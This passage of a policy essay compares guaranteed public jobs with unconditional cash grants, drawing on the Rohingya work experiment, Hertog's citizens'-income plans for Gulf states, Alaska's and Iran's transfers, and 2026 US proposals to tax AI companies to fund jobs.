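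India's new law also requires public work to stop for 60 days a year in the farming season, so that farmers can find labor. In Minsky's design, farmers would attract workers by offering more than the public wage. The Indian law instead withdraws public jobs when laborers could otherwise use them to bargain for higher pay.

### Work and cash in a refugee camp

Argentina, Austria and India all tried to provide useful work, so none of their programs shows whether make-work would have helped people less. They also don't separate the effect of working from the effect of being paid, but an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh does.

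About 780,000 Rohingya fled Myanmar for Bangladesh in late 2017. They are not allowed to take formal jobs there, and they spend much of the day with nothing to do. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 adults in three camps, none of whom had worked in the previous two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each neighborhood to receive work, receive cash or serve as a comparison group.

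The work lasted eight weeks. About three days a week, workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and marked on picture sheets what 15 neighbors were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day and paid an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week. All three groups also answered a five-minute weekly survey. The cash group received the same amount as the workers just for answering it, and the comparison group received 50 taka. The researchers estimated that 450 taka could at least double what a refugee could consume in a week.

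Hussam and colleagues combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three related measures into an index. Compared with the group that received 50 taka, work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that another study found after a year of weekly counseling for mothers in the camps. Workers were also about ten percentage points less likely to be depressed, in a population where 78% were depressed at the start.

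The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. These results are much harder to fake than reports of happiness, which people may exaggerate to please an employer. At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week, and about 70% were willing to do it unpaid (the paper's abstract gives 66%). Around 55% still chose the unpaid work when they could have had 200 taka ($2.50) for answering a short survey instead.

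The refugees did not think the work was pointless, however. The researchers had told them that aid organizations wanted accurate information about life in the camps to improve their services. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of work that people knew to be useless.

Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that this sense of purpose explained the benefits. Workers' sense of their standing in the community rose only slightly, and most of that rise came from their sense of standing in their own families. Men who worked felt more valuable to their families, while men who received cash seemed to feel less so. But all the workers had heard the same explanation, so the experiment could not show what would have happened without it. Testing that would require another group to fill in the same sheets after being told that nobody would read them.

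### Would people benefit from useless work?

Laboratory experiments have come closer to testing useless work. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid people to assemble Lego figures, paying them less for each new one. People built about eleven figures before stopping when the researchers put the finished ones aside, but about seven when the researchers took each one apart in front of them. Both groups had the same pay scale.

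People may not need a very good reason to keep busy. In *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*, Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010) let students either hand in a questionnaire nearby and wait, or walk farther to hand it in. Most waited when both places offered the same candy, but most walked when the candy was different. The walkers were happier afterwards. The paper's two experiments lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence about a career.

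Workers may also find value in jobs that outsiders consider useless. Hussam and colleagues cite a study by Soffia, Wood and Burchell in which 94% of people in supposedly useless or alienating occupations regarded their work as meaningful. But those people had ordinary jobs that an employer had some reason to pay for. People whom the state employs only to keep them busy may see their work differently.

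Previous careers seem to matter too. In Argentina, the poorest and least educated women got the most from Jefes. Participants with more education and experience of regular jobs often liked helping their community but did not consider it "real work" and were keen to return to their old occupations. Quinz and Flecker concluded from interviews in Marienthal that the benefits depended on giving participants purposeful work that suited their health and circumstances. An unemployed accountant might therefore get much less from a token job than a refugee who has had nothing to do for two years.

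This evidence favors useful work, but it does not show that make-work has no benefits. A pointless job could still give people a routine and colleagues. It would probably give them self-respect only if they believed the work was necessary, and a government could not keep millions of people believing that for decades. Staff in Kuwait's overfilled ministries, for example, can see how little there is to do.

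### If private jobs do not come back

None of these programs operated during a permanent loss of jobs across a whole society. At its peak, Jefes employed 13% of the labor force, during a crisis that ended. The first group in Gramatneusiedl was 62 people in a labor force of around 4,000. Most Indian participants work in the program only a few weeks a year and have to earn the rest of their living elsewhere.

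The refugee camps most resemble a society without jobs, since only 11% of participants had worked in the month before the experiment. But Hussam and colleagues employed only five people in each neighborhood, for two months. Being one of the few with a job may give a man standing in his family that he would not have if every neighbor had the same job.

The buffer stock also depends on private firms hiring again. Suppose automation left only 300,000 ordinary jobs in the invented country with a million workers. The program would then employ 700,000 people at $1,500 a month, or $12.6 billion a year, with no recovery to reduce the bill. The low wage would no longer serve its purpose, because most of these people would have no better jobs to move to and could never expect to earn more.

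## Would cash have served citizens better than government jobs?

A government can give its citizens an income without employing them. Hertog has been proposing this for oil-rich states since at least his 2014 post for the London School of Economics (LSE). He suggested that GCC governments stop hiring people they didn't need, raise domestic energy prices, and in return give every adult citizen an unconditional cash grant, modeled on the oil dividend that Alaska pays its residents.

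The plan includes energy because Gulf states sell fuel and electricity at home for far less than they would fetch abroad. These low prices also share out the oil wealth, but a family with a villa and four cars gets much more of it than a family in a small apartment. Equal cash payments would favor poorer households and also reach people whom the ministries never hired.

### One job seeker under each system

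Hertog expects citizens to work more in the private sector under a citizens' income, even though it would also pay people who don't work. Under a job guarantee, citizens receive their share of the oil money through a government salary and lose it if they move to a private firm. They would keep a citizens' income wherever they worked.

The graduate in the earlier example could earn $1,500 a month in a private firm or $3,000 in a ministry. Suppose the state now pays a grant of $700 a month. Ministry staff still take home $3,000, but $700 of it counts as their grant.

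| Graduate's choice | Monthly income, job guarantee | Monthly income, citizens' income |
|---|---|---|
| No job | $0 | $700 |
| Private job | $1,500 | $2,200 |
| Ministry job | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Advantage of the ministry over the private firm | $1,500 | $800 |

The grant also raises the chance of success a graduate needs to justify waiting for a government post. If waiting takes five years of a thirty-year working life, it pays off on average when the chance of getting a post is above 20% without the grant, or above 37.5% with it. If the government also hires fewer people, the actual chance falls, and more graduates should take the private job at once. But the grant would cover some living costs, so someone without family money could now afford to wait.

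The table also shows why Hertog wants the grant to count as part of existing civil servants' pay. If the state paid it on top, ministry staff would get $3,700 and their advantage over private workers would return to $1,500. The government would have spent a great deal without making private work relatively more attractive. Hertog would allow lower-paid staff a small supplement to cover their higher energy bills.

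Whether a grant leads people to work more depends on what they would otherwise do. The grant lowers what a private firm must offer the graduate to match the ministry from $3,000 to $2,300, which makes it easier for citizens to compete with migrants. Someone who would otherwise stay at home still gains $1,500 by taking the private job, but may want it less with $700 already coming in. Hertog accepts that people would work less with a grant than in a state that shared no wealth, but he claims that a grant would do less harm than the present system. That holds only if governments stop offering better-paid government jobs.

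### What Kuwait could pay

Hertog tested the idea of cash payments for Kuwait in an LSE project, *Estimating the Economic Impact of Alternative Wealth Distribution Policies in Kuwait* (2018–2021). His *Reforming the Gulf rentier state* starts from savings of 1.8 billion dinars (about $5.9 billion) a year on energy subsidies. Shared equally, that would give every Kuwaiti, including children, 112 dinars a month. Hertog prefers to give government employees much smaller payments than other citizens, because they already receive oil money through their salaries.

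| Recipients | Monthly grant | Approximate number | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults outside government | 213 dinars ($700) | 410,000 | 1.05 billion dinars |
| Adults in government | 60 dinars ($200) | 335,000 | 0.24 billion dinars |
| Children | 72 dinars ($230) | 590,000 | 0.51 billion dinars |

The number of government employees is Hertog's figure for 2018, and the other two numbers are calculated from his totals. Only 64,000 Kuwaitis had private jobs that year, so about 85% of the adults entitled to the full grant did not have one. Many were retired, studying or running a household. At first, the plan would therefore mostly pay people who were not working. Any effect on employment would have to come from later decisions, especially by young people.

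In *The case for an Arabian universal basic income* (The Jordan Times, 2020), Hertog describes the effect of cash grants on work in terms of the pay gap between government and private employees, rather than the number of jobs. Kuwaitis in government earned about $1,400 a month more than those in private firms. Private employees would receive $500 more in grants, which would shrink the gap to $900. He estimates that cutting the public payroll by 10% would fund another $650 a month for each adult outside government, reducing the gap to about $250. This estimate is plausible, since paying 410,000 people $650 a month would take about $3.2 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Kuwait's public salary budget.

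The subsidy saving is less certain. Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts* puts all subsidies in a recent Kuwaiti budget at 1.12 billion dinars, well below the 1.8 billion that Hertog expected to save on energy alone. The two figures may measure different things, because when Kuwait burns oil at home that it could have sold abroad at a higher price, the lost revenue need not appear in the budget as spending. If so, part of the money for the grants would have to come from exporting the fuel that households no longer used. The grants would then depend on the oil price and, as the war of 2026 showed, on whether tankers can get through the Strait of Hormuz.

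Hertog finds that every type of Kuwaiti household he modeled would gain, even if it used as much energy as before. In the group that spends least, a household with two adults outside government would gain 1,409 dinars per person a year after paying its higher bills. In the group that spends most, a household with two government employees would gain only 26 dinars per person, or about $85. The calculation leaves out that the children in this family would lose much of their chance of a ministry job. If one of them would otherwise have got such a job, the family could be much worse off.

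Kuwait has already tried part of the idea by topping up the pay of citizens in private firms. *Redefining the social contract*, a report by Hertog and the consultancy Strategy& (Moujaes, Zaki et al.), credits the top-ups with moving some Kuwaitis into private work, but says that repeated raises for public employees undercut them. From 2014 to 2019, the number of Kuwaitis in public jobs grew by 4.5% a year while the number in private jobs fell by 0.3% a year, according to *Move aims at reviving weak private sector* (Arab Times, 2021). Cash for private employees evidently does little while the state keeps hiring and raising public pay.

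### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents of all ages a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people qualified for $1,000 each plus $200 toward energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

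*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. It found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. If total employment did not change, some people must have moved from full-time to part-time work. Jones and Marinescu think residents' spending created local jobs, which offset any reduction in the number of people who wanted to work. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which supports that explanation.

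This is good evidence that a small permanent payment does not make people give up work. But $1,000 a year is only $83 a month, about an eighth of Hertog's main grant for Kuwait. Extra spending would also create fewer jobs for Kuwaitis, because the shops and restaurants that benefited would mostly hire foreigners.

### Iran's transfers and inflation

Iran exchanged subsidies for cash on a larger scale. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, and began paying 455,000 rials (about $45) a month per household member, usually into an account held by the male head. The payments came to more than a quarter of the median household's income. Nearly everyone qualified, and the price increases met little popular resistance. The Arab Reform Initiative's *A Slice of Knafeh for Everyone* describes the programs in Iran and Alaska as the closest any government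 has come to a universal basic income.

The government promised more than the higher energy prices brought in, and it covered part of the shortfall by borrowing from the central bank. That added to inflation, though international sanctions and the collapse of the currency in 2012 probably added more. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials for over a decade while prices rose roughly tenfold, so it lost about nine-tenths of its value. Inflation also reduced the real value of the new energy prices, and fuel became cheap again.

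Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) studied the early years of Iran's cash payments, when they were still worth a lot. They found no evidence that the payments reduced work overall. People in their twenties may have worked somewhat less, while some service workers worked longer hours, perhaps because the cash helped them expand small businesses. Their result is more relevant to Hertog's plan than the Alaskan one, because the payments were much larger relative to incomes. But Iranian families also faced much higher energy bills, which gave them a reason to keep working.

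Gulf states are less exposed to inflation of this kind because most peg their currencies to the dollar. But even at 2% inflation, a fixed grant loses almost a fifth of its value in ten years. Hertog suggests linking the grant to a long-term average of oil income, which would protect the budget better than it would protect recipients.

### Saudi Arabia's Citizen's Account

Saudi Arabia began the Citizen's Account in 2017 to compensate families for higher energy prices and the new value-added tax. It pays about 10 million people, roughly half of all Saudis, and the amount depends on household income and size. That makes it cheaper than a citizens' income that paid everyone the same.

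An income limit also means that families lose benefits when they earn more. Moujaes and colleagues describe a hypothetical Saudi official whose family received 1,400 riyals a month until a promotion put it over the limit. If the promotion had raised his monthly salary by 1,400 riyals, the family would have gained nothing. Withdrawing the benefit gradually would reduce this effect but not remove it. An unconditional grant avoids it, which is one of Hertog's main reasons for preferring one.

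The Citizen's Account cannot show how Saudis would respond to Hertog's full plan, because it does not exchange jobs for cash. The government did slow its hiring in the same years, but it did not offer the payments to young people as compensation for lost posts, and families with a public employee can receive them too.

### Could the cash grow as the payroll did?

A ruler who wants to calm a protest can raise a grant as easily as announce new jobs. The Saudi king did something similar in 2022, when he ordered extra payments through the Citizen's Account because of rising prices. The government then extended them repeatedly. A government could also end up paying a grant while keeping the surplus jobs it was supposed to replace.

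Basic Income Today's *New policy paper in Kuwait proposes that a high universal basic income* describes a plan by an investment consultant, Al-Salim, to pay every adult Kuwaiti citizen about $50,000 a year. Paying 745,000 adults would cost about $37 billion a year, which is more than Kuwait's budget for government salaries and six times what Hertog's plan would save on subsidies.

Alaska has had the opposite problem. Under a 2018 rule, the state draws about 5% of the fund's value each year, and legislators decide how to split the money between dividends and services. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, reports that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation. Kaznacheev believes that the dividend gives residents a reason to watch how the state manages its oil money, and repeats the local view that interfering with it is dangerous for politicians. Yet legislators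 have let it shrink, even though almost every voter receives it.

Cash is easier to cut than a payroll, which helps an oil state's budget but protects citizens' income much less than a permanent post does. According to an Arab Times summary of an article in The Banker, Hertog wants Kuwait to write the cash grant into its constitution to prevent later governments from returning to patronage. That might not be enough, because Kuwait's emir suspended several articles of the constitution in 2024.

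### Would people stop working?

Trials of larger payments have had mixed results. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied an American experiment that gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. A German trial paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and found no significant fall in work. Few people would leave a career for a payment that ends after three years, so a lifelong grant could have a larger effect. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief by researchers who helped evaluate the German trial and the Marienthal job guarantee, compares cash payments with guaranteed jobs.

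Family size matters too. Under Hertog's plan for Kuwait, a couple with four children and no government job would receive about $2,300 a month. That is less than a typical Kuwaiti salary, but in some families one parent would probably choose not to work. Hertog considers that better than making that parent sit in an office to qualify for a share of the oil revenue. If the office did not need the employee, nobody else is worse off when he or she stays at home.

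Citizens may still be worse off at home with a grant than in a government job. The Rohingya refugees who received work benefited more than those who received the same amount in cash. People who live on a grant have to find colleagues, a title and a reason to leave the house for themselves. That is reasonable to expect where employers are hiring, but harder for a 50-year-old official who has only ever worked in a ministry.

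Hertog's more recent proposals put more emphasis on paying people who work. Moujaes and colleagues suggest that when a private-sector worker earns less than 10,000 riyals a month, Saudi Arabia should pay half the shortfall, up to 3,000 riyals. Someone earning 6,000 would receive another 2,000. They estimate that this would cost 57 billion riyals a year, about a tenth of what the state spends on public salaries. They still consider a basic income a serious option, especially for Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and would let governments combine the two.

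Under a wage top-up scheme, an employee whose pay rose from 6,000 to 8,000 riyals would lose 1,000 riyals of support and so keep only half the raise. The scheme would also make ghost employment more profitable, since a firm that registered a citizen at 4,000 riyals would entitle that person to 3,000 more from the state. Moujaes and colleagues want governments to check wage and household records for suspicious patterns. A citizens' income would not need these checks, because citizens would not need a job to receive it.

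### Why no Gulf state has made the exchange

Hertog presented his plan at a 2021 workshop, and Freer (2021) describes the discussion. Michael Herb, a political scientist, stressed that Kuwait's parliament had made unpopular welfare reforms impossible. Tim Callen, then at the IMF, agreed that cash would distort the economy less than public jobs, but few countries had made such a change, so there was no successful model to copy. Freer added that the constitutions of all six monarchies contain clauses about work, and that Bahrain's says the state "guarantees the provision of job opportunities for its citizens."

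The constitutions are probably a minor obstacle. The official memorandum on Kuwait's constitution says that the state must provide work only as far as it can afford to, and Saudi Arabia and Oman cut back their hiring despite the work clauses in theirs. Parliament does not fully explain the delay. Kuwait has had no sitting parliament since 2024, yet The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit* reported in 2026 that political pressure still hindered radical changes to government pay.

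Public employees have the most to lose from reform, and they are well organized. Hertog argues that they should support it anyway, because many of their children cannot get government posts and because gradual cuts now could prevent mass dismissals later. But a parent with a secure job may reasonably think some other family will bear those cuts. Business owners worry about losing cheap foreign labor. Hertog answers that citizens with a second income would accept lower wages, which would help firms but also pass some of the public money to employers.

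Replacing jobs with cash is harder because the state would have to start paying the grant at once, while most of the payroll savings would arrive over decades as employees retired. Young citizens would have to give up their chance of a public job in return for a payment that a later government could reduce. Rulers would also lose the ability to grant jobs as favors to particular people.

The difference in wealth between the Gulf states may explain even more. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates can best afford a citizens' income, but they can also still afford to hire, so they have little need to offer citizens cash in exchange for the job guarantee. Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia needed to cut hiring and largely did so without offering every citizen an income in return. Once young people have lost the guarantee, the government has no pressing reason to compensate them for it.

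A 2025 opinion piece in the Oman Observer, *Why Oman should consider a universal basic income*, proposed starting with vulnerable groups and paying part of the money as digital coupons that expire after 60 or 90 days. The coupons would help local shops, but the plan would lose much of the appeal of a citizens' income because the payment would be neither universal nor entirely cash.

### Paying citizens from AI wealth

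Interest in cash payments revived in 2026 because of AI, mainly among consultants and academics. In Fast Company Middle East's *The AI dividend*, Jad Haddad of the consultancy Oliver Wyman argued that Gulf governments could share the gains from AI more easily than others because they own so much of the industry. State-backed investors control AI companies such as Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in Abu Dhabi, so the state could collect profits as an owner and rely less on taxing them. No Gulf government has announced a plan to pay citizens from this income.

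Haddad put the six states' sovereign wealth at about $4.8 trillion, most of which is not invested in AI. If they all withdrew 3% a year, as Norway does, they could pay each of their roughly 27 million citizens about $440 a month. But the wealth is unevenly spread. Saudi Arabia has nearly three-quarters of the citizens, and withdrawing 3% of its main fund each year would give each of them only about $120 a month. Haddad warned that governments have already committed these assets to other purposes, including the needs of future generations.

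Asma Derja, founder of the Ethical AI Alliance, objected in Fast Company Middle East that much of today's AI wealth is high company valuations rather than profits. A government cannot pay a monthly grant from a rise in a share price unless it sells the shares or borrows against them. She also pointed out that Gulf welfare programs mostly exclude foreigners. In Kuwait, where foreigners make up about 86% of the workforce, most people whose jobs AI might replace would receive nothing from a citizens' income.

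## Could taxes on AI pay for guaranteed jobs?

Members of Congress proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, and one bill would spend most of the money on hiring people. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, would tax AI companies and use the revenue for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on August 6 with two other House Democrats. The House has not voted on it. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

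### Who would pay

The tax would apply to companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, or that sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill's provisions, adds companies that modify such models and lists exemptions for some research and nonprofit uses. Each company would calculate two amounts every year and pay the larger one:

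tax = max(2% × market value of tokens processed, 3% × revenue from AI services)

AI companies measure and bill for use in tokens, which are small units of text, often parts of words. A company would owe more under the token calculation only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would normally owe $300 million. If it also ran a popular free chatbot that brought the total value of its tokens to $20 billion, it would owe $400 million.

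Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that using two measures would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. Companies could redefine it, because each decides how its own models split a prompt into tokens, and different models split the same prompt into different numbers of them (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026, *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*). But the bill taxes the value of tokens, not their number, so a company that split every token in two and halved the price of each would owe the same tax. Tokens that nobody bought, such as those in the free chatbot's answers, would be harder to value.

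Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, may involve no sale. According to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that used such a model to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax. Tax inspectors would therefore have to work out why a company was spending less on staff. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer new associates without laying anyone off. The firm could say it hired fewer people because it had less work that year.

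### Rates that rise with unemployment

The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both rise by formula above that. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which adds "discouraged workers" to the official count of the unemployed. These workers want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none for them. U-4 still excludes people who retire early or go back to college because they can't find work, so AI could push many people out of the labor force without raising the tax.

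*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) compares a tax on AI to the fee that American telephone companies pay to subsidize service for poorer households. Regulators adjust that fee every quarter to raise the amount needed. Casar wanted the tax to create jobs as fast as AI eliminated them. In oil states, by contrast, revenue often falls just when more people need work.

However, the formula lowers the tax rate as the program hires people, because they count as employed. Suppose AI pushes U-4 to 10%, the tax rate rises, and the program hires enough people to bring U-4 down to 6%. The rate then falls, but the new staff still need their salaries, and the bill gives priority to permanent jobs. Unless AI revenue had grown a great deal, the program could not bring unemployment back to 5% and keep paying for the jobs it had created. Basing the rate on the number of people in the program would avoid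 this problem.

### Does the bill guarantee anyone a job?

States, cities, tribes, schools, nonprofits and other organizations would compete for grants to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing, infrastructure and local news. The plan would not guarantee anyone a job, because an unemployed person would have to apply to one of these organizations and could be turned down. The number of jobs would depend on how much the tax raised, and the administration could spend up to a fifth of the money on training.

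The jobs would provide at least 30 hours of work a week and pay at least the minimum wage that applies locally. They would include health insurance comparable to what federal employees get and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to carry out the main duties, so a city could not take a grant for classroom assistants and spend it on software. But if software could do a job just as well for much less money, employing a person because the law required it would be close to make-work.

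*AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a draft bill from Senator Brian Schatz that would tax AI companies' revenue and help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs. A second draft bill would trigger an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. As described, neither bill would give individuals a right to a job.

Representative Ayanna Pressley's proposal comes closer to a true guarantee. She has reintroduced a House resolution calling for a federal job guarantee that would pay at least $25 an hour for locally run jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). If adopted, the resolution would only state the House's position, and Congress would still have to pass a law to create and fund the program.

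Senator Cory Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman want to test a job guarantee first. *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot* (2026) describes a program in up to 15 communities with high unemployment, offering a living wage, health insurance and paid leave. They first introduced the bill in 2018, and they argue for it by citing low pay and the cost of living, without mentioning AI. This trial could answer questions that the Gramatneusiedl trial was too small to settle, such as whether private employers lose staff. It would work best if the government chose the communities at random from a longer list of eligible ones.

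### What ten million jobs would cost

At Pressley's $25 an hour, someone who works 40 hours a week all year (2,080 hours) earns $52,000. If benefits, equipment and supervision add 25%, each job costs $65,000 a year, and ten million jobs cost $650 billion. The 25% is a low estimate, since benefits alone add more than that for the average American employer. Ten million people are about 6% of the American labor force. The Works Progress Administration, the New Deal program that inspired Casar's bill, employed roughly the same share at its peak in 1938.

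The government would recover some of the money. Participants and the government, as their employer, would pay about $8,000 in payroll taxes on each salary, and some participants would otherwise have claimed unemployment benefits. In Austria these savings covered most of the cost of a guaranteed job, but American states normally pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, so the savings would be much smaller after that.

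The AI industry's revenue is still small compared with this bill. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A 3% tax on that would raise $3 billion, enough for about 46,000 jobs at $65,000 each. Google, Meta and others would pay the tax too, so the total would be higher, but even ten times the revenue would fund fewer than half a million jobs. The table shows how many of these jobs different tax rates could fund.

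| AI revenue a year | Jobs at 3% | Jobs at 10% | Jobs at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 46,000 | 154,000 | 462,000 |
| $1 trillion | 462,000 | 1.5 million | 4.6 million |
| $5 trillion | 2.3 million | 7.7 million | 23 million |

These figures assume that a higher tax would not reduce AI sales, which is least believable at 30%. Some in the industry accept the lower rates. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company would be willing to pay 10% on tokens.

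Cheaper jobs would let the same money employ more people. A 30-hour job at $15 an hour, with $10,000 of benefits and running costs, comes to about $33,000 a year, so $3 billion would pay for 90,000 of them. A higher wage also attracts more applicants. According to Booker's release, nearly 40 million Americans earn less than $17 an hour, and a guaranteed job at $25 would raise their pay by at least $8 an hour. If a quarter of them took one, they would fill about ten million places, not counting anyone displaced by AI.

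Even the pilot could cost more than the tax would raise at first. If each of 15 communities had a labor force of 100,000 and 8% unemployment, hiring all 120,000 unemployed people at $65,000 each would cost $7.8 billion a year.

### Cheap AI is a poor thing to tax

AI revenue could grow very quickly. If it doubled every year from $100 billion, it would reach $5 trillion in less than six years. But the number of people who lose their jobs might grow just as quickly, so revenue per displaced worker matters more than total revenue.

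Say a company replaces an employee who costs it $65,000 a year with an AI service that costs $10,000. A 3% tax on the service raises $300. The government would need the tax from about 217 such replacements to pay for one guaranteed job at $65,000. Even if it taxed away the entire $10,000, it could pay for less than a sixth of one. Most of the gain is the $55,000 the company saves, which goes to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. The cheaper AI becomes, the less a tax on AI sales can raise for each person it replaces.

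This is a strong reason to tax profits and wealth more widely. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect an AI-specific tax to slow adoption without raising enough to reduce the national debt much. They would reform capital taxation in general instead. Wamhoff and colleagues at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy describe several ways to do this. Congress could tax investors every year on the growth in value of their shares. Under current law, investors owe tax on that gain only when they sell, and it is never taxed if they die first. Congress could also stop companies from reporting their profits in countries with very low taxes.

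Casar answers that a company may fire people long before AI makes anyone a profit, while a tax on AI use starts to raise money at once. This is a fair point, since several AI companies have lost money while their sales grew. It is less persuasive for the companies that buy AI, whose costs should fall soon after they cut staff.

Casar also wants the tax to make automation less attractive. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll taxes on most wages and nothing comparable on software. Companies can also deduct the full price of a machine from their taxable income in the year they buy it, but deduct an employee's salary year by year. Wamhoff and colleagues compare spending $500,000 on a machine with spending it on an employee over ten years, and find that the tax code treats the machine much more favorably.

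A 3% tax on AI would offset less than half of the payroll tax difference, and it would sometimes make production more expensive without benefiting workers. Suppose a hospital needs to sort ten million old scans, and an AI service can do it for $100,000. No radiologist would have done this job, but the hospital still pays $3,000 in tax. Economists generally prefer to tax what a business earns, because a tax on what it uses can lead it to produce more wastefully. Casar accepts slower adoption of AI as "a feature as much as a bug," because it would give workers more time to adjust.

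### When wages stop paying for government

Shifting income from wages to profits can leave the government with less to spend. If automation moved 10% of national income from employees to company owners in a $30 trillion economy, slightly smaller than America's, $3 trillion in wages would become profits. The 21% federal corporate tax would raise $630 billion from those profits, almost enough to pay for ten million guaranteed jobs. But the government would lose the tax it had collected on the same money as wages. If that tax was 25%, the loss would be $750 billion, leaving the government $120 billion worse off before paying for any jobs.

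Growth would change this result more than any plausible token tax. If AI also made the economy a fifth larger and the owners received all of the gain, the tax on the additional $6 trillion would be $1.26 trillion. After making up the $120 billion, the government could pay for about 17.5 million jobs. Companies usually pay less than the official rate, so the real figure would be lower. If AI replaced workers without producing much more, the government would have to support more people with less tax revenue.

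In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what a government should tax as labor's share of income falls. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labor but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They find that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue at this stage. An old objection, that such taxes discourage work by reducing what a wage can buy, matters much less when human work produces little of the output. A consumption tax also reaches people who live on profits or inherited wealth when they spend it.

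Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year on consumption, so a 3% tax on all of it would raise about $600 billion, enough to pay for 9.2 million jobs. That is 200 times what the same rate would raise on $100 billion of AI revenue. But everyone would pay the tax, including people who had just lost their jobs, and it would take a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend more of what they earn. Spending the money on jobs would return much of it to people without work, but pensioners would pay the tax without getting one of the jobs.

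The second stage is much more speculative. Autonomous AI systems would produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources themselves, for example to build more computers. Taxes on human consumption would therefore miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing these systems like harvesting a forest, because cutting more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate then depends on how much people value income today over income later. A government with millions of salaries to pay every month would be tempted to tax too much too early.

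### Taxes on data centers and electricity

Several proposals would tax the buildings and power that AI needs. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by large data centers, which Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. That would pay for about 27,000 guaranteed jobs, though Salinas wants to spend it on housing, public lands and other local projects. The tax is easy to calculate from meter readings, except at sites that generate their own power. It would also reward companies for making AI more efficient, so revenue might grow much more slowly than AI use.

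Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would also raise money from AI infrastructure, to avoid taxing the use of AI, and would spend it on programs that help workers through changes in the labor market. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a plan to tax both AI and digital advertising to fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Advertising would give the fund an established source of income, which would help if AI revenue fell short.

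### Could the companies leave?

An AI company can serve American customers from a data center in another country, so a tax on American data centers gives it a reason to build elsewhere. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation's Andrew Lautz, Richard DiSalvo and Garrett Watson made this objection to separate proposals by Warner and Senator Ron Wyden to remove a tax break for data centers. The three analysts would prefer to tax the resulting profits. But companies can move profits too, and technology companies have been especially good at it.

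Customers are much harder to move than computers. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use at the point of sale, as many countries already do with foreign streaming services. A company that sold to an American bank would owe the same tax whether its computers were in Texas or Norway, so the tax would give it little reason to leave. If the tax also covered American companies' sales abroad, those companies would be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

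A related objection is that an American company that pays more for AI may lose business to a Chinese one that does not. Casar replied that he had no interest in a "race to the bottom" in which workers in both countries lose. His reply states his priorities but does not address how large the disadvantage would be. At a tax rate of 3%, it should be small, because AI is a minor part of most companies' costs. At 30%, many American companies would have good reason to switch to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and run them privately.

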